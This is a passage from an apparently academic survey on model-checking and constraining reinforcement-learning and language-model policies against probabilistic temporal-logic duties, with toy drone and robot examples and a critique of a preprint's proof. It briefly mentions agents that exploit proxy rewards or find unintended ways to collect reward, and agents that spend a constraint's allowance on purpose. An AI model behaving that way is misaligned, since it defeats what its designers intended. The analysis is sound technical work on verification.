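Recent work has focused on the trained policy. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses what is now the standard method, which applies the learned policy to the MDP and passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) extended the method to language models in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. Starting from the initial state, their tool describes each state in a prompt, reads an action from the model's reply, and adds only the states that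 action can lead to, so it never builds parts of the MDP that the agent cannot reach.

One of their tests was Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with holes in it. Four of the five language models fell into the water with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of 0, but its Markov chain contained only four states and the goal is six moves from the start, so it could never have reached the goal. Like the drone that hovers forever in a side street, it was safe because it never made the trip. Checking an "until" formula would have revealed this.

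These were small models of roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The method's restrictions are more lasting. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same action, and each prompt described only the current state. Many language-model agents also act on a record of what they have already done. Checking such an agent would require including that record in each state, and the number of states would grow very quickly. Querying the model in every state is also slow. A small reasoning model took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

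Showing that a trained policy nearly always agrees with the optimal one is not a substitute for checking the trained policy itself. Gross (2026), *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, provides a counterexample. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, wrote the weights of small policy networks directly, without training, and Storm checked the networks. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on fewer than 4 units of fuel. An action counted as optimal if it maximized the probability of meeting this requirement.

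One of the networks chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states, yet met the requirement with probability 1. After seeing a list of the network's mistakes, the language model revised the weights. The new network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met the requirement with probability 0. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the probability returned to 1. A policy may visit only a small part of the MDP, so thousands of mistakes in states it never reaches have no effect on whether it meets the requirement, while a single mistake in a state it does reach can make every run fail.

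Gross also took six networks that always completed two jobs and gave them a third. Four always completed it and two never did. Those two failed in states that come after the second job. The two-job model ended before those states, so no check on that model could have found the fault. A check of the optimal policy has the same limitation, because it covers only what the designer put into the model.

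*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) instead checks the text a language model produces, treating the output as a Markov chain and applying PCTL to it. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying what language-model agents should do, and safety has to be probabilistic for agents that behave randomly. A PCTL check can show that an agent breaks a written rule, but not whether the agent's own rewards support that rule.

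An engineer could run both checks on the same MDP, since they differ only in the policy given to the model checker. For an agent that writes software or browses the web, the harder problem is obtaining an MDP with a manageable set of states, known transition probabilities and rewards that represent the agent's purpose.

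## Maximising reward subject to a duty

If an agent's optimal policy fails a check, the designer can keep the mission's rewards and look for the best policy among those that pass. For an initial state s₀ and a PCTL formula φ, the task is to

maximise V^π(s₀) over the policies π whose Markov chain satisfies φ at s₀.

A policy is *feasible* if it satisfies φ. Makarova and Abbas treat φ as the content of a duty, and their method does not require the second reward that the duty would be derived from.

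In the toy city, let φ be P≥0.75(G ¬playground), evaluated at the corner. A drone that always goes *around* is feasible, while one that always goes *ahead* is not. The duty therefore seems to cost the mission about 6.5, but two less obvious policies are also feasible and lose a little less:

| Policy at the corner | Value | Probability of staying out of the playground |
|---|---|---|
| Always *ahead* | 75.8 | 0.125 |
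| Always *around* | 69.3 | 0.875 |
| *Around* on the first two attempts, then *ahead* | 69.5 | 0.845 |
| *Ahead* with probability 1/6 on each attempt | 70.4 | 0.75 |

A drone that goes ahead with probability w on each attempt stays out of the playground with probability 0.875 − 0.75w and has a value of 69.3 + 6.5w. Its value rises with w, so the best w is the largest that satisfies the bound, 1/6.

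### Spending the allowance

The designer probably did not intend this. The bound was set below 1 because the drone can slip, but to maximise reward the drone uses that allowance on purpose, rolling a die and heading for the playground on every six.

When an agent maximises discounted reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so no playground penalty would make the die-rolling policy the only optimal one. With a penalty below 9.9 the drone always goes ahead, and with one above 9.9 it always goes around. Constraints can therefore select behaviour that rewards alone cannot. *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) shows this with a similar example. One action is always safe and reaches the target half the time. The other reaches it more often but ends in an unsafe state with probability 0.4. If the agent must stay safe with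 probability at least 0.9, the best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.25, because 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

In another of their examples, the best policy requires memory. The objective is to visit a certain state infinitely often, and the constraint is that, with probability at least 0.9, the agent does not do so. A memoryless policy that gives the visit any chance at every step will visit the state infinitely often, which breaks the constraint. Under the best policy, the agent chooses at random once, at the start. With probability 0.1 it commits to visiting the state infinitely often, and otherwise it commits to staying away. Wagner and colleagues prove that mixing two memoryless policies in this way is always enough for constraints of this type.

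A policy that chooses at random at the start can meet a duty at s₀ and be certain to defeat its purpose one step later. The drone that goes around twice has a milder form of this problem. If it hits a wall both times, it is still at the corner and then heads straight for the playground, with only a 0.125 chance of staying out. The constraint allows this because φ applies only at the start. A designer who wants the bound to hold on every visit to the corner must include this in the formula, as P≥1(G(corner → P≥0.75(G ¬playground))).

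One could also consider only deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone, as Makarova and Abbas do. In the toy city that leaves only *around*. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) reports that, even with this restriction, deciding whether any policy satisfies a given PCTL formula is NP-complete. For policies that may use randomness and their whole history, the paper lists the problem as open for PCTL without step limits. The problem becomes undecidable if formulas may contain operators such as "within n steps", which EAU's language includes. A single bound on an "until" formula is much easier, since the designer only has to compute the highest probability that any policy attains and compare it with the threshold.

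In the toy city, that highest probability is 0.875, so no policy would be feasible with a threshold of 0.9. The designer would have to choose a fallback, because the formula doesn't specify what to do in that case.

### Costs, runs and priorities

Research on safe reinforcement learning usually uses *constrained MDPs*, in which the agent also receives a cost signal and has to keep the expected discounted total cost below a limit. This differs from a bound on probability. Suppose each step in the playground costs 1, with no discounting. A drone that crosses for one step with probability 0.5 has an expected cost of 0.5. A second drone enters with probability 0.05 but then hovers there for 20 steps, so its expected cost is 1. Only the first drone meets a cost limit of 0.75, but only the second meets a duty to stay out with probability at least 0.75.

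Discounting makes the mismatch worse. With γ = 0.9, a single step in the playground fourteen steps into the run has a discounted cost of 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23. A drone could therefore stay under a cost limit of 0.25 by loitering first, even if it was then certain to fly over the children. A designer can avoid both problems by counting the cost only once, on the first entry, and not discounting it. The expected cost is then the probability of ever entering the playground, and the two approaches agree for a single bound.

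Wagner and colleagues constrain the agent with *ω-regular* conditions, which are true or false of a whole infinite run. An example is "visits the charging station infinitely often and never enters the playground". P≥0.75(G ¬playground) is also a constraint of this type, with a probability threshold added. PCTL differs because it allows these thresholds to be nested. For example, P≥0.9(G P≥0.8(F hospital)) requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the drone always remains in a position from which it is at least 80% likely to reach the hospital. No condition on single runs can express this, because a run does not include the probabilities of its alternatives.

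Not all of this literature uses thresholds. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller et al., 2024) looks for the highest reward among policies that meet the condition with certainty. The toy city has no such policies, since even a drone that goes around can slip. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses a *lexicographic* order, in which the agent first satisfies the specification as well as it can and uses reward only to break ties. This always gives an answer when a best policy exists, but the answer can be poor. If the drone could also land at the corner, it could stay out of the playground for certain, so under a lexicographic order it would land there and never deliver anything. A drone with a threshold of 0.75 could still go around.

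Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) make the same criticism of lexicographic priorities in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. They observe that when an agent cannot avoid some risk of violating the most important norm, it may ignore its mission and every other norm to reduce that risk slightly.

### Punishments, forced actions and shields

Neufeld and colleagues put the norms into the reward. In their *normative restraining bolts*, a small automaton monitors the run for each way of violating a norm and subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever it detects a violation. They punish violations rather than reward compliance because an agent that gets a bonus for every compliant step may prolong its run to collect more bonuses. For example, a drone rewarded at each step for staying out of the playground would have a reason never to reach its destination.

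This is partly the reward tuning that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wanted to avoid, since the punishment that works still varies from map to map. But Neufeld and colleagues use a program that tries different punishments and judges the resulting policies by how well they comply, so the designer specifies the desired compliance rather than the punishment. The method also works with neural networks, which they demonstrate in a Pac-Man maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. It can also represent contrary-to-duty norms, by punishing a failure to make amends separately from the original violation. A PCTL constraint at the start state, by contrast, classifies policies as feasible or infeasible and does not rank the infeasible ones.

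In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) attach duties to single actions. Their agent watches expert demonstrations, infers which actions are obligatory or permitted in certain states, and has to take the obligatory ones. If the expert always went around at the corner, the drone would have to go around too. This shrinks the learning problem considerably. But the constraint no longer includes probability, so it doesn't show how likely the drone is to end up in the playground anyway.

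A *shield* is a filter outside the policy that blocks actions that would break a specification, or replaces them with acceptable ones. A normative supervisor is similar, but it checks actions against an explicit set of norms, and when every action violates a norm it can let through the least bad one. Either can make an agent behave well without improving its policy. If a shield replaces *ahead* with *around* at the corner, the drone avoids the playground as reliably as one whose own policy chose *around*, but its rewards still favour *ahead*.

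If somebody removed the shield, that drone would go back to *ahead*, and its probability of staying out of the playground would fall from 0.875 to 0.125, because the obligation never becomes part of its policy. This matters if somebody copies the policy to another machine or trains it further without the shield. It is not an objection to shields as safety devices, since people who deploy them intend to leave them in place.

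### Following two gradients

A designer can also change the policy itself. In 2024, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced an algorithm that modifies a reference policy so that it meets an obligation. One way to make such changes is to use gradients, which give the direction in which to adjust a policy's parameters so that some quantity rises fastest. The designer can compute one gradient for expected utility and another for the probability of satisfying the formula, then average the two directions at every step or alternate between them.

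The toy city shows how averaging can go wrong. The only parameter is w, the probability of going ahead. Raising w increases the value at a rate of 6.5 and lowers the probability of staying out at a rate of 0.75. The plain average of 6.5 and −0.75 is positive, so the drone would learn always to go ahead. If the designer first rescales both gradients to length 1, they cancel, and w stays at its starting value. A rule that improves safety whenever the drone breaks the bound, and utility otherwise, would settle near w = 1/6. On a larger map the two gradients are rarely exact opposites, but they can still conflict in the cells that matter most for the duty. Gradient methods can also settle on a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall.

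### Changing one state at a time

Makarova and Abbas adapt *policy improvement*, a standard method that repeatedly changes a policy's action in one state if the change raises the policy's value. For a duty P≥λ(Φ U Ψ), their 2025 algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from a feasible policy, such as one that maximises the probability of Φ U Ψ.
2. Compute the value V(s) of each state s under the current policy, and the probability x(s) that a run from s satisfies Φ U Ψ.
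3. In a state s, give each action a the score Y(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) x(s′), summing over next states s′. Admit the actions whose score is at least λ. If the formula cannot be satisfied from s, admit every action.
4. Switch to the admitted action with the highest value, provided this improves on the current one.
5. Go through the states in this way until a full pass changes nothing.

At the corner, with *around* as the current action and the duty P≥0.75(¬playground U hospital), *ahead* scores 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.275. The algorithm therefore rejects it and keeps *around*.

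According to the paper's theorem, the algorithm stops at a feasible policy that is a local maximum, so switching to another valid action in a single state cannot raise the utility without breaking the constraint. The proof starts with a feasible policy, and each switch keeps the policy feasible because the algorithm considers only admitted actions. Each switch also raises the value of some state, so no policy can recur. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the algorithm must stop, and it stops only when no admitted switch would help.

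### Where the proof fails

The preprint's feasibility step is wrong as stated. The duty concerns the probability at the initial state, but the algorithm compares λ with a score calculated at whichever state it is changing.

Suppose the start leads to a state u or to failure, with probability 0.5 each. At u, action a always reaches the goal, while b reaches it with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails. Staying at the goal gives a reward of 1 per step, staying at failure gives 2, the other states give 0, and γ is 0.9. The duty is to reach the goal with probability at least 0.5.

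| | a at u | b at u |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the action at u | 1 | 0.6 |
| Value of u | 9 | 12.6 |
| Value of the start | 13.05 | 14.67 |
| Probability of reaching the goal from the start | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The algorithm must begin with a because no other policy is feasible. At u, it admits b because 0.6 is above 0.5, and switches to b because b is worth more. The probability from the start then drops from 0.5 to 0.3, and the agent no longer fulfils its duty. The only action at the start now scores 0.3, so the algorithm can no longer admit any action there. The preprint does not cover this case.

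This failure is awkward because it occurs when the mission rewards the agent for failing, which is when the constraint is needed most. Half of the runs fail before reaching u, and the test at u does not count them. To make up for those runs, an agent at u has to reach the goal with certainty.

Testing only at the initial state would not be enough either, because the score is calculated as if the agent reverts to its old action when it returns to that state. Suppose the duty is to reach the goal with probability at least 0.8, and the agent's old action at the start reaches it for certain. Another action, c, reaches the goal with probability 0.1, fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent at the start. The score of c is 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, so the algorithm admits it. With the same rewards as before, c also has a slightly higher value (9.18 against 9). But once the policy has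 changed, the agent chooses c every time it is back at the start. The probability x of reaching the goal then satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.8x, so x is 0.5, which is below the required 0.8.

The test can also reject good policies. Suppose the start in the first example leads instead to u or to the goal, with probability 0.5 each, and b reaches the goal from u with probability 0.4. A policy that chooses b then reaches the goal from the start with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, above the required 0.5, and has higher utility than one that chooses a. The algorithm still rejects b because 0.4 is below 0.5. The policy it returns is therefore a local maximum among valid policies only if "valid" means "admitted by the test", since switching from a to b would raise the utility and still fulfil the duty.

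A simple repair is to make each proposed switch provisionally, run the model checker on the new policy, and accept the switch only if φ is still true at the initial state. This is slower, because every proposal requires solving another system of equations, but it is no harder in principle. Every accepted policy is then feasible, and the rest of the proof holds unchanged.

The repair also helps with nested formulas. Makarova and Abbas suggest the usual recursive method for these, which first labels each state with the subformulas true there. In P≥0.9(G P≥0.8(F hospital)), for example, whether a cell satisfies the inner formula depends on the policy, which the algorithm keeps changing, so labels from an earlier round may be out of date. Ohlmann and colleagues stress that in policy synthesis a single policy must satisfy all the nested operators together. Checking the whole formula again for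 each new policy respects this requirement.

### A robot that stops too early

Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two small MDPs and compared its results with a brute-force search over all deterministic policies. In the more revealing test, a robot moves among six locations, starting at s₀. Location s₁ is a hazard, and the robot can never leave s₂ or s₃. The rewards at s₀ to s₅ are 1, 2, 3, 20, 0 and 0, so with γ = 0.9 the discounted return is 30 from s₂ and 200 from s₃. The duty is P≥0.3(F s₂), which requires the robot to reach s₂, the less rewarding of the two final locations, with probability at least 0.3.

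Under the best feasible policy, the robot goes east from s₀ to s₁ and then south, which leads to s₂ or s₄ with equal probability. From s₄ it goes west until it reaches s₃. This policy satisfies the duty with probability 0.5 and has a value of 78.71. The algorithm started from a policy with a value of 14.64, under which a robot at s₄ moves back and forth between s₄ and s₅ forever. It changed the action at s₁ to east, which leads straight to s₂. This raised the value to 26.03. The algorithm then changed the action at s₅ and stopped, with a policy that had about a third of the best feasible policy's value.

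To do better, the robot has to go west at s₄, which makes going south from s₁ worthwhile. Switching to west at s₄ cannot harm the duty at that point, because a robot that goes east twice never visits s₄. But going west from s₄ never leads to s₂, so a test based only on the probability from s₄ rejects the switch.

PRISM's published transition probabilities for this robot reproduce all three reported values, so the run can be followed by hand. On the second pass, the preprint's definition gives *west* a score at s₄ of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. This is above 0.3, so the algorithm should have made the switch. The experiment's program seems to have used a stricter test, perhaps the probability after the switch, which is 0.

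With the repaired test, the run from the same starting policy instead reaches the global optimum of 78.71. It accepts *east* at s₁, and then *west* at s₄ because the duty at s₀ still holds. On the next pass, going south from s₁ is worth 91.4 and going east is worth 29. Going south lowers the probability of reaching s₂ from 1 to 0.5, but the duty permits this, so the run switches to *south*.

The repaired algorithm can still get stuck. Suppose a drone starts by moving to one of two junctions with equal probability. Each junction has a shortcut over the playground, worth 1 at the first junction and 5 at the second, and the duty is to stay out of the playground with probability at least 0.5. The duty permits the shortcut at one junction but not at both. If the algorithm considers the first junction first, it takes the shortcut there and then has to reject the better one. It never switches, because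 giving up the first shortcut would lower the value unless it changed the action at the second junction at the same time.

The results on the other MDP, which has four states, are hard to reconcile. For the duty P≥0.4(F s₃), the algorithm improved a policy worth 69.98 to one worth 71.05, the global optimum. For P≥0.56(¬s₃ U s₂), Makarova and Abbas report that the algorithm reached the global optimum, which they give as 69.98. But the last change in the first case affected only the action at s₂, and it raised the probability of reaching s₃ from 0.44 to 1. The remaining 0.56 of paths must therefore reach s₂ before s₃. So unless the unrounded probability is below 0.56, the policy worth 71.05 also satisfies the second duty, and 69.98 is not the optimum.

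### Exploring at random

To help the algorithm escape local optima, Makarova and Abbas have it pick an admitted action at random with probability ε, and accept the chosen action even if the value falls. They ran it 100 times for each of several values of ε. For the six-location robot with the duty P≥0.85(¬hazard U goal), where the goal is s₂ or s₃, ε = 0.4 worked best, with 42 of the 100 runs reaching a global optimum. Smaller values left more runs stuck, and larger ones kept the policy from converging.

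That is a low success rate for so small a problem. The robot has two actions in four of its locations and one in the others, so there are 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies, few enough to check by brute force, and two of them are optimal for this duty. Keeping the best of several runs would help, since at this rate the chance that five independent runs all miss the optimum is 0.58⁵, or about 7%. But the success rate would be unknown on problems too large for brute force, and these experiments don't show how it changes with problem size.

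Makarova and Abbas add that if ε is above 0, the algorithm will eventually visit a globally optimal policy with probability 1, though they concede that this is little more than brute force. This holds only if the test admits the actions the optimal policy needs. In the example where b reaches the goal with probability 0.4, the algorithm never admits b, and exploration cannot find it because the random choices come only from admitted actions.

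### Probabilities that a state still owes

A test on single states can be sound if its threshold varies from state to state. Let p(s) be the probability of success that the agent must still secure from state s. At the start, p equals the threshold in the duty. The average of p over an action's possible next states must be at least p at the present state, and p(s) cannot exceed the policy's probability of success from s. In the counterexample to the proof, p is 0.5 at the start and must be 0 at failure, so 0.5 × p(u) + 0.5 × 0 must be at least 0.5. This forces p(u) = 1 and rules out b. When the start leads to u or to the goal, p(u) can be 0, and b is acceptable.

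Ohlmann and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They enlarge the MDP so that local inequalities on its transitions guarantee that the whole formula holds, even when it contains nested probability bounds. For a restricted language they call Continuing PCTL, they turn this construction into a value-iteration algorithm that finds a feasible policy whenever some policy meets slightly higher thresholds.

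Their algorithm does not maximise a reward among the feasible policies, so it could provide a starting point for a search like Makarova and Abbas's but not replace it. The language also replaces "until" with a weaker operator that does not require the awaited event to happen. As a result, it cannot require the drone to reach the hospital, though it can require the drone to stay out of the playground with probability at least 0.75.

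## Where the value behind a duty comes from

Unlike the constrained search, which takes a duty as given, EAU derives duties from value, so its duties can be no better than the rewards behind them. With its original rewards, the drone at the corner has a duty to enter the playground with probability at least 0.8. If somebody rewarded it for leaking over the playground instead of for deliveries, it would have a duty to leak there.

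### Two readings of "the agent ought"

Whether this is absurd depends on what "ought" means. "The drone ought to enter the playground" is true on a *descriptive* reading, where "ought" describes what the drone's reward makes it pursue, but false on a *normative* reading, where the sentence means that entering the playground is right.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain the term descriptively in their 2022 paper. They say that an agent with a duty to bring about a state of affairs is one that, by acting optimally, "is seeking to reach that state of affairs". One of their examples is a self-driving car that may put other people at risk to protect its passengers. They want designers and other drivers to know about this permission, and they do not suggest that anyone should approve of it. But they also speak of "ethical obligations", which invites the normative reading.

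The descriptive reading supports the normative one only if the reward correctly measures what matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that it usually does not. In its model, the designer's true reward is too complex to write down, so the agent optimises a proxy. A model checker run on that agent finds the duties that follow from the proxy. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, objects more generally that an optimal policy carries no moral weight. What an agent's reward signals lead it to do is a fact, and Roff follows David Hume in holding that no "ought" follows from facts alone.

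### Does maximising reward make an agent a utilitarian?

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas hold that EAU is utilitarian in name only and does not commit anyone to a particular ethical framework. Roff, by contrast, argues that reinforcement learning in general rests on an unstated hedonistic act utilitarianism. Reward, like pleasure and pain, is a non-moral signal that defines the good, and the agent judges each act by the reward it expects the act to bring. Roff expects the old objections to utilitarianism to return as safety problems. For example, an agent that finds an unintended way to collect reward is like a hedonist who plugs into Robert Nozick's experience machine, which supplies pleasant experiences in place of a real life.

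The charge of hedonism seems mistaken, because a designer can attach reward to anything. *From computational ethics to morality* (2023) points out that a reward defined only on one individual's interests formalises ethical egoism, while another reward could cover the interests of all humanity. A reward can even encode a set of rules. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh encode any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state by giving the agent +1 when it takes the policy's action and -1 otherwise. If the policy is never to deceive a patient, whatever the consequences, an agent that maximises this reward never deceives one. But to write this reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state.

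Roff's criticism is stronger when it concerns the form of the theory. Maximising expected reward requires that any two outcomes be comparable, and that enough of one good can make up for the loss of another. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that rewards can encode only goals that involve no incomparability or incommensurability. In the review *Agency and Deontic Logic*, Bartha similarly objects that Horty's use of a single number for each history makes sense only within utilitarianism. Bartha would also let orderings leave some histories unranked, to make room for contractarian theories. EAU leaves open what has value but fixes how values combine, so the statement that it commits nobody to an ethical framework is too strong.

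### A second reward behind the duty

Makarova and Abbas separate the agent's mission from its duties. Their example is a home care robot that reminds an elderly person to take medication, helps with the shower and prepares breakfast. The robot is rewarded for finishing these tasks quickly. The household also expects breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and medication to follow breakfast every day except fasting days, and it lets the person linger over coffee. Putting all this into one reward would be difficult, so Makarova and Abbas state the expectations as duties.

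In EAU, however, a duty has to come from some value. Their account of where it comes from has five steps:

1. The mission reward R encodes the task. A policy that maximises its expected discounted sum accomplishes the mission.
2. An agent ought to bring about whatever is true on all the histories of its best actions.
3. The value that makes those actions best is the expected discounted sum of some reward on states, the *deontic reward* R_d.
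4. So satisfying a duty means acting optimally for R_d.
5. So the best policy that satisfies the duty is the one with the highest mission value among all the policies that maximise R_d.

Makarova and Abbas call step 3 natural but not essential, and they never write R_d down.

Step 4 does not follow from steps 2 and 3. Those steps imply that an agent that acts optimally satisfies its duties, but an agent can also satisfy a duty without acting optimally. For example, someone who burns the letter satisfies the duty to post it or burn it, but does not do the best thing. Step 4 requires a deontic reward whose optimal policies are *exactly* the policies that satisfy the duty, and sometimes no such reward exists.

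### Three actions and a threshold

Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*, which reach a goal with probabilities 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. If the agent doesn't reach the goal, it ends in failure. The agent has a duty to reach the goal with probability at least 0.75, so *b* and *c* are acceptable and *a* is not.

Let G be the deontic value of being at the goal and F the deontic value of failure. Apart from a reward at the start and a discount factor, which are the same for all three actions, an action that succeeds with probability p is worth

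pG + (1 − p)F = F + p(G − F).

Actions *b* and *c* are equally good only if 0.8(G − F) = 0.9(G − F), which requires G = F. But then *a* is equally good too, so no reward on these states makes *b* and *c* the only best actions.

| Deontic values | Best actions | Strongest duty to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| G > F | *c* | with probability at least 0.9 |
| G = F | *a*, *b* and *c* | with probability at least 0.6 |
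| G < F | *a* | with probability at least 0.6 |

The failure of step 4 affects step 5. Suppose a badly designed mission assigns a value of 10 to the goal and 20 to failure, so that *a*, *b* and *c* have expected mission values of 14, 12 and 11. The action with the highest mission value that satisfies the duty is *b*. If a designer first maximised a deontic reward with G > F, only *c* would remain, and the mission values would not affect the choice. With G = F, the agent would choose *a* because it has the highest mission value, and would break its duty.

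It is easier to find a deontic reward whose optimal policies all satisfy the duty, without requiring every policy that satisfies the duty to be optimal. Any reward with G > F does this here. But even this is impossible for some duties. A PCTL duty can require reaching the goal with a probability between 0.7 and 0.85, for example, and only *b* does so. An action's value is linear in p, so *b* is never the only best action.

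### Rewards on actions

A designer could reward the actions directly, giving 1 for *b* or *c* and 0 for *a*. This works for the three actions, but the designer must calculate which actions meet the threshold before writing the reward. If wear and tear later reduced *b*'s chance of success to 0.7, *b* would still get a reward of 1.

Rewards on actions can also fail when there is more than one choice. Suppose a drone always passes two junctions in turn, and at each it can keep to the street or take a shortcut that carries it over a playground with probability 0.2. Its duty is to stay out of the playgrounds with probability at least 0.75. That probability is 1 with no shortcuts, 0.8 with one, and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with two, so the drone may take either shortcut but not both. If taking only the first shortcut is as good as taking none, the two actions at the first junction have the same deontic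 value, and by the same reasoning so do the two at the second. Taking both shortcuts is then as good as taking neither, even though taking both violates the duty.

This is an instance of a general result. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define a task as a set of acceptable policies and look for a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between two actions in each of two states, and any reward that makes three of the four policies optimal also makes the fourth optimal. Another task that no reward can express is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. They also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no such reward.

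Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, so a designer with a small MDP could test step 4 directly. But the algorithm needs a list of the acceptable policies, and to make that list the designer must first check every policy against the duty.

If the agent may choose at random, rewards on actions cannot capture the duty even for the single choice. An agent that tosses a fair coin between *a* and *c* reaches the goal with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, which just meets the duty. The deontic value of the coin toss is the average of the values of *a* and *c*, so the toss can be as good as *c* only if *a* is as good as *c*. But *a* alone reaches the goal with probability 0.6, which does not meet the duty.

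### What a single reward cannot express

The coin toss shows that a duty with a threshold violates independence, one of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four axioms of expected utility. Independence requires that if two options are equally good, mixing each with the same third option leaves them equally good. Both *b* and *c* satisfy the duty, but a coin toss between *b* and *a* succeeds with probability 0.7, too low to satisfy the duty, while one between *c* and *a* succeeds with probability 0.75, which is high enough. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) shows that, under certain assumptions, a reward can represent an agent's goals if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy these four axioms and a fifth.

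Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove related results about orderings of policies. Because training often stops short of the optimum, they want a reward that ranks imperfect policies correctly as well as making the right policy optimal. Optimality alone is too easy a requirement in their view, since any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some reward. They show that if a single reward can replace several, a weighted sum of them can too. It follows that no single reward can express an ordering by the number of thresholds a policy reaches, provided that some policy reaches a threshold that another misses. Except in degenerate cases, no single reward can express an ordering that first puts a threshold on one reward and then maximises another. Makarova and Abbas's problem has this second form, so in general no penalty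 added to the mission reward can reproduce it.

These results suggest a repair to step 4. An undiscounted deontic reward of 1 for first reaching the goal has an expected total equal to the probability of reaching it, like the one-off cost for entering the playground. The agent then satisfies the duty if this expected total is *at least 0.75*, and need not maximise it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes biological drives in the same way. Body temperature and blood sugar have lethal limits, so a drive works more like a minimum to meet than a quantity to maximise. The double bound that only *b* satisfies requires two such minimums, 0.7 for reaching the goal and 0.15 for missing it. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies when several rewards can pick out acceptable policies that a single reward cannot.

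Duties about ability raise another problem. Skalse and Abate call a task *modal* if it depends on what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". In any known environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly, but no single reward does so in all environments unless the modal part makes no difference. Using a reward, the designer of a drone that must always be able to return to base would have to list every cell from which the base is reachable and revise the list whenever a street closed, whereas a stit formula can state the ability once for all maps.

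### Results about temporal logic

Makarova and Abbas rely on a different impossibility result, about linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs with operators such as "always" and "eventually" but has no probability bounds. They cite Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) for the claim that no reward on single steps can capture every LTL requirement. But that paper, *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proves a limit on learning instead. Suppose one of two actions leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. An agent that doesn't know which is which has to try them. However many attempts it makes, p could be so small that it probably sees no result, so no fixed number of attempts can guarantee a nearly optimal policy.

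The result about expressing LTL comes from *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur and colleagues, 2021), which shows that no general method turns LTL formulas into discounted rewards with the right optimal policies when the transition probabilities are unknown. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) examines long-run average rewards instead. If a car should visit a petrol station exactly once, a reward that depends only on single steps fails, because a car that has visited once and a car that never visits can drive around the same loop forever and receive the same average reward. A reward that also depends on a small memory, here a count of visits, solves the problem for all LTL formulas.

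Those two results concern maximising the probability of a formula, so they do not settle the case of a threshold. Makarova and Abbas note that LTL and PCTL can each express things the other cannot, and they only suspect that the impossibility extends to PCTL. The double bound confirms their suspicion for rewards on states, using three actions and one step.

### Values on whole histories

Makarova and Abbas suggest that if no reward on single steps works, the value of a history may not be a sum of rewards. Horty's theory allows this, since it assigns values directly to histories. A designer can therefore give the value 1 to all the histories of *b* and *c* and 0 to all those of *a*, which makes *b* and *c* the best actions, as required. The same method works for the two junctions, with 0 for histories that contain both shortcuts and 1 for the rest. The method doesn't help with coin tosses,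 but EAU's strategies don't include them.

Under this assignment, a history on which *a* succeeds by luck has value 0 and one on which *b* fails has value 1, so the value no longer measures how well things turn out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calls a reward consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. By that definition, this value is not consequentialist. That may be acceptable for a duty about risk, as in Broersen's view of the two drunk drivers. The assignment also has a practical drawback, since Makarova and Abbas observe that a system might need unbounded memory to track which history it is on.

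Makarova and Abbas also concede a deeper problem. The designer needs a criterion, preferably a formal one, for deciding which histories get which values. In the example, the criterion is that the agent took an action with at least a 0.75 chance of success, which is the duty itself. The designer therefore derives the value from the duty, when EAU was supposed to do the reverse. They say this circularity seems to remove the need for a deontic utility, contrary to the basic premise of stit theories of obligation.

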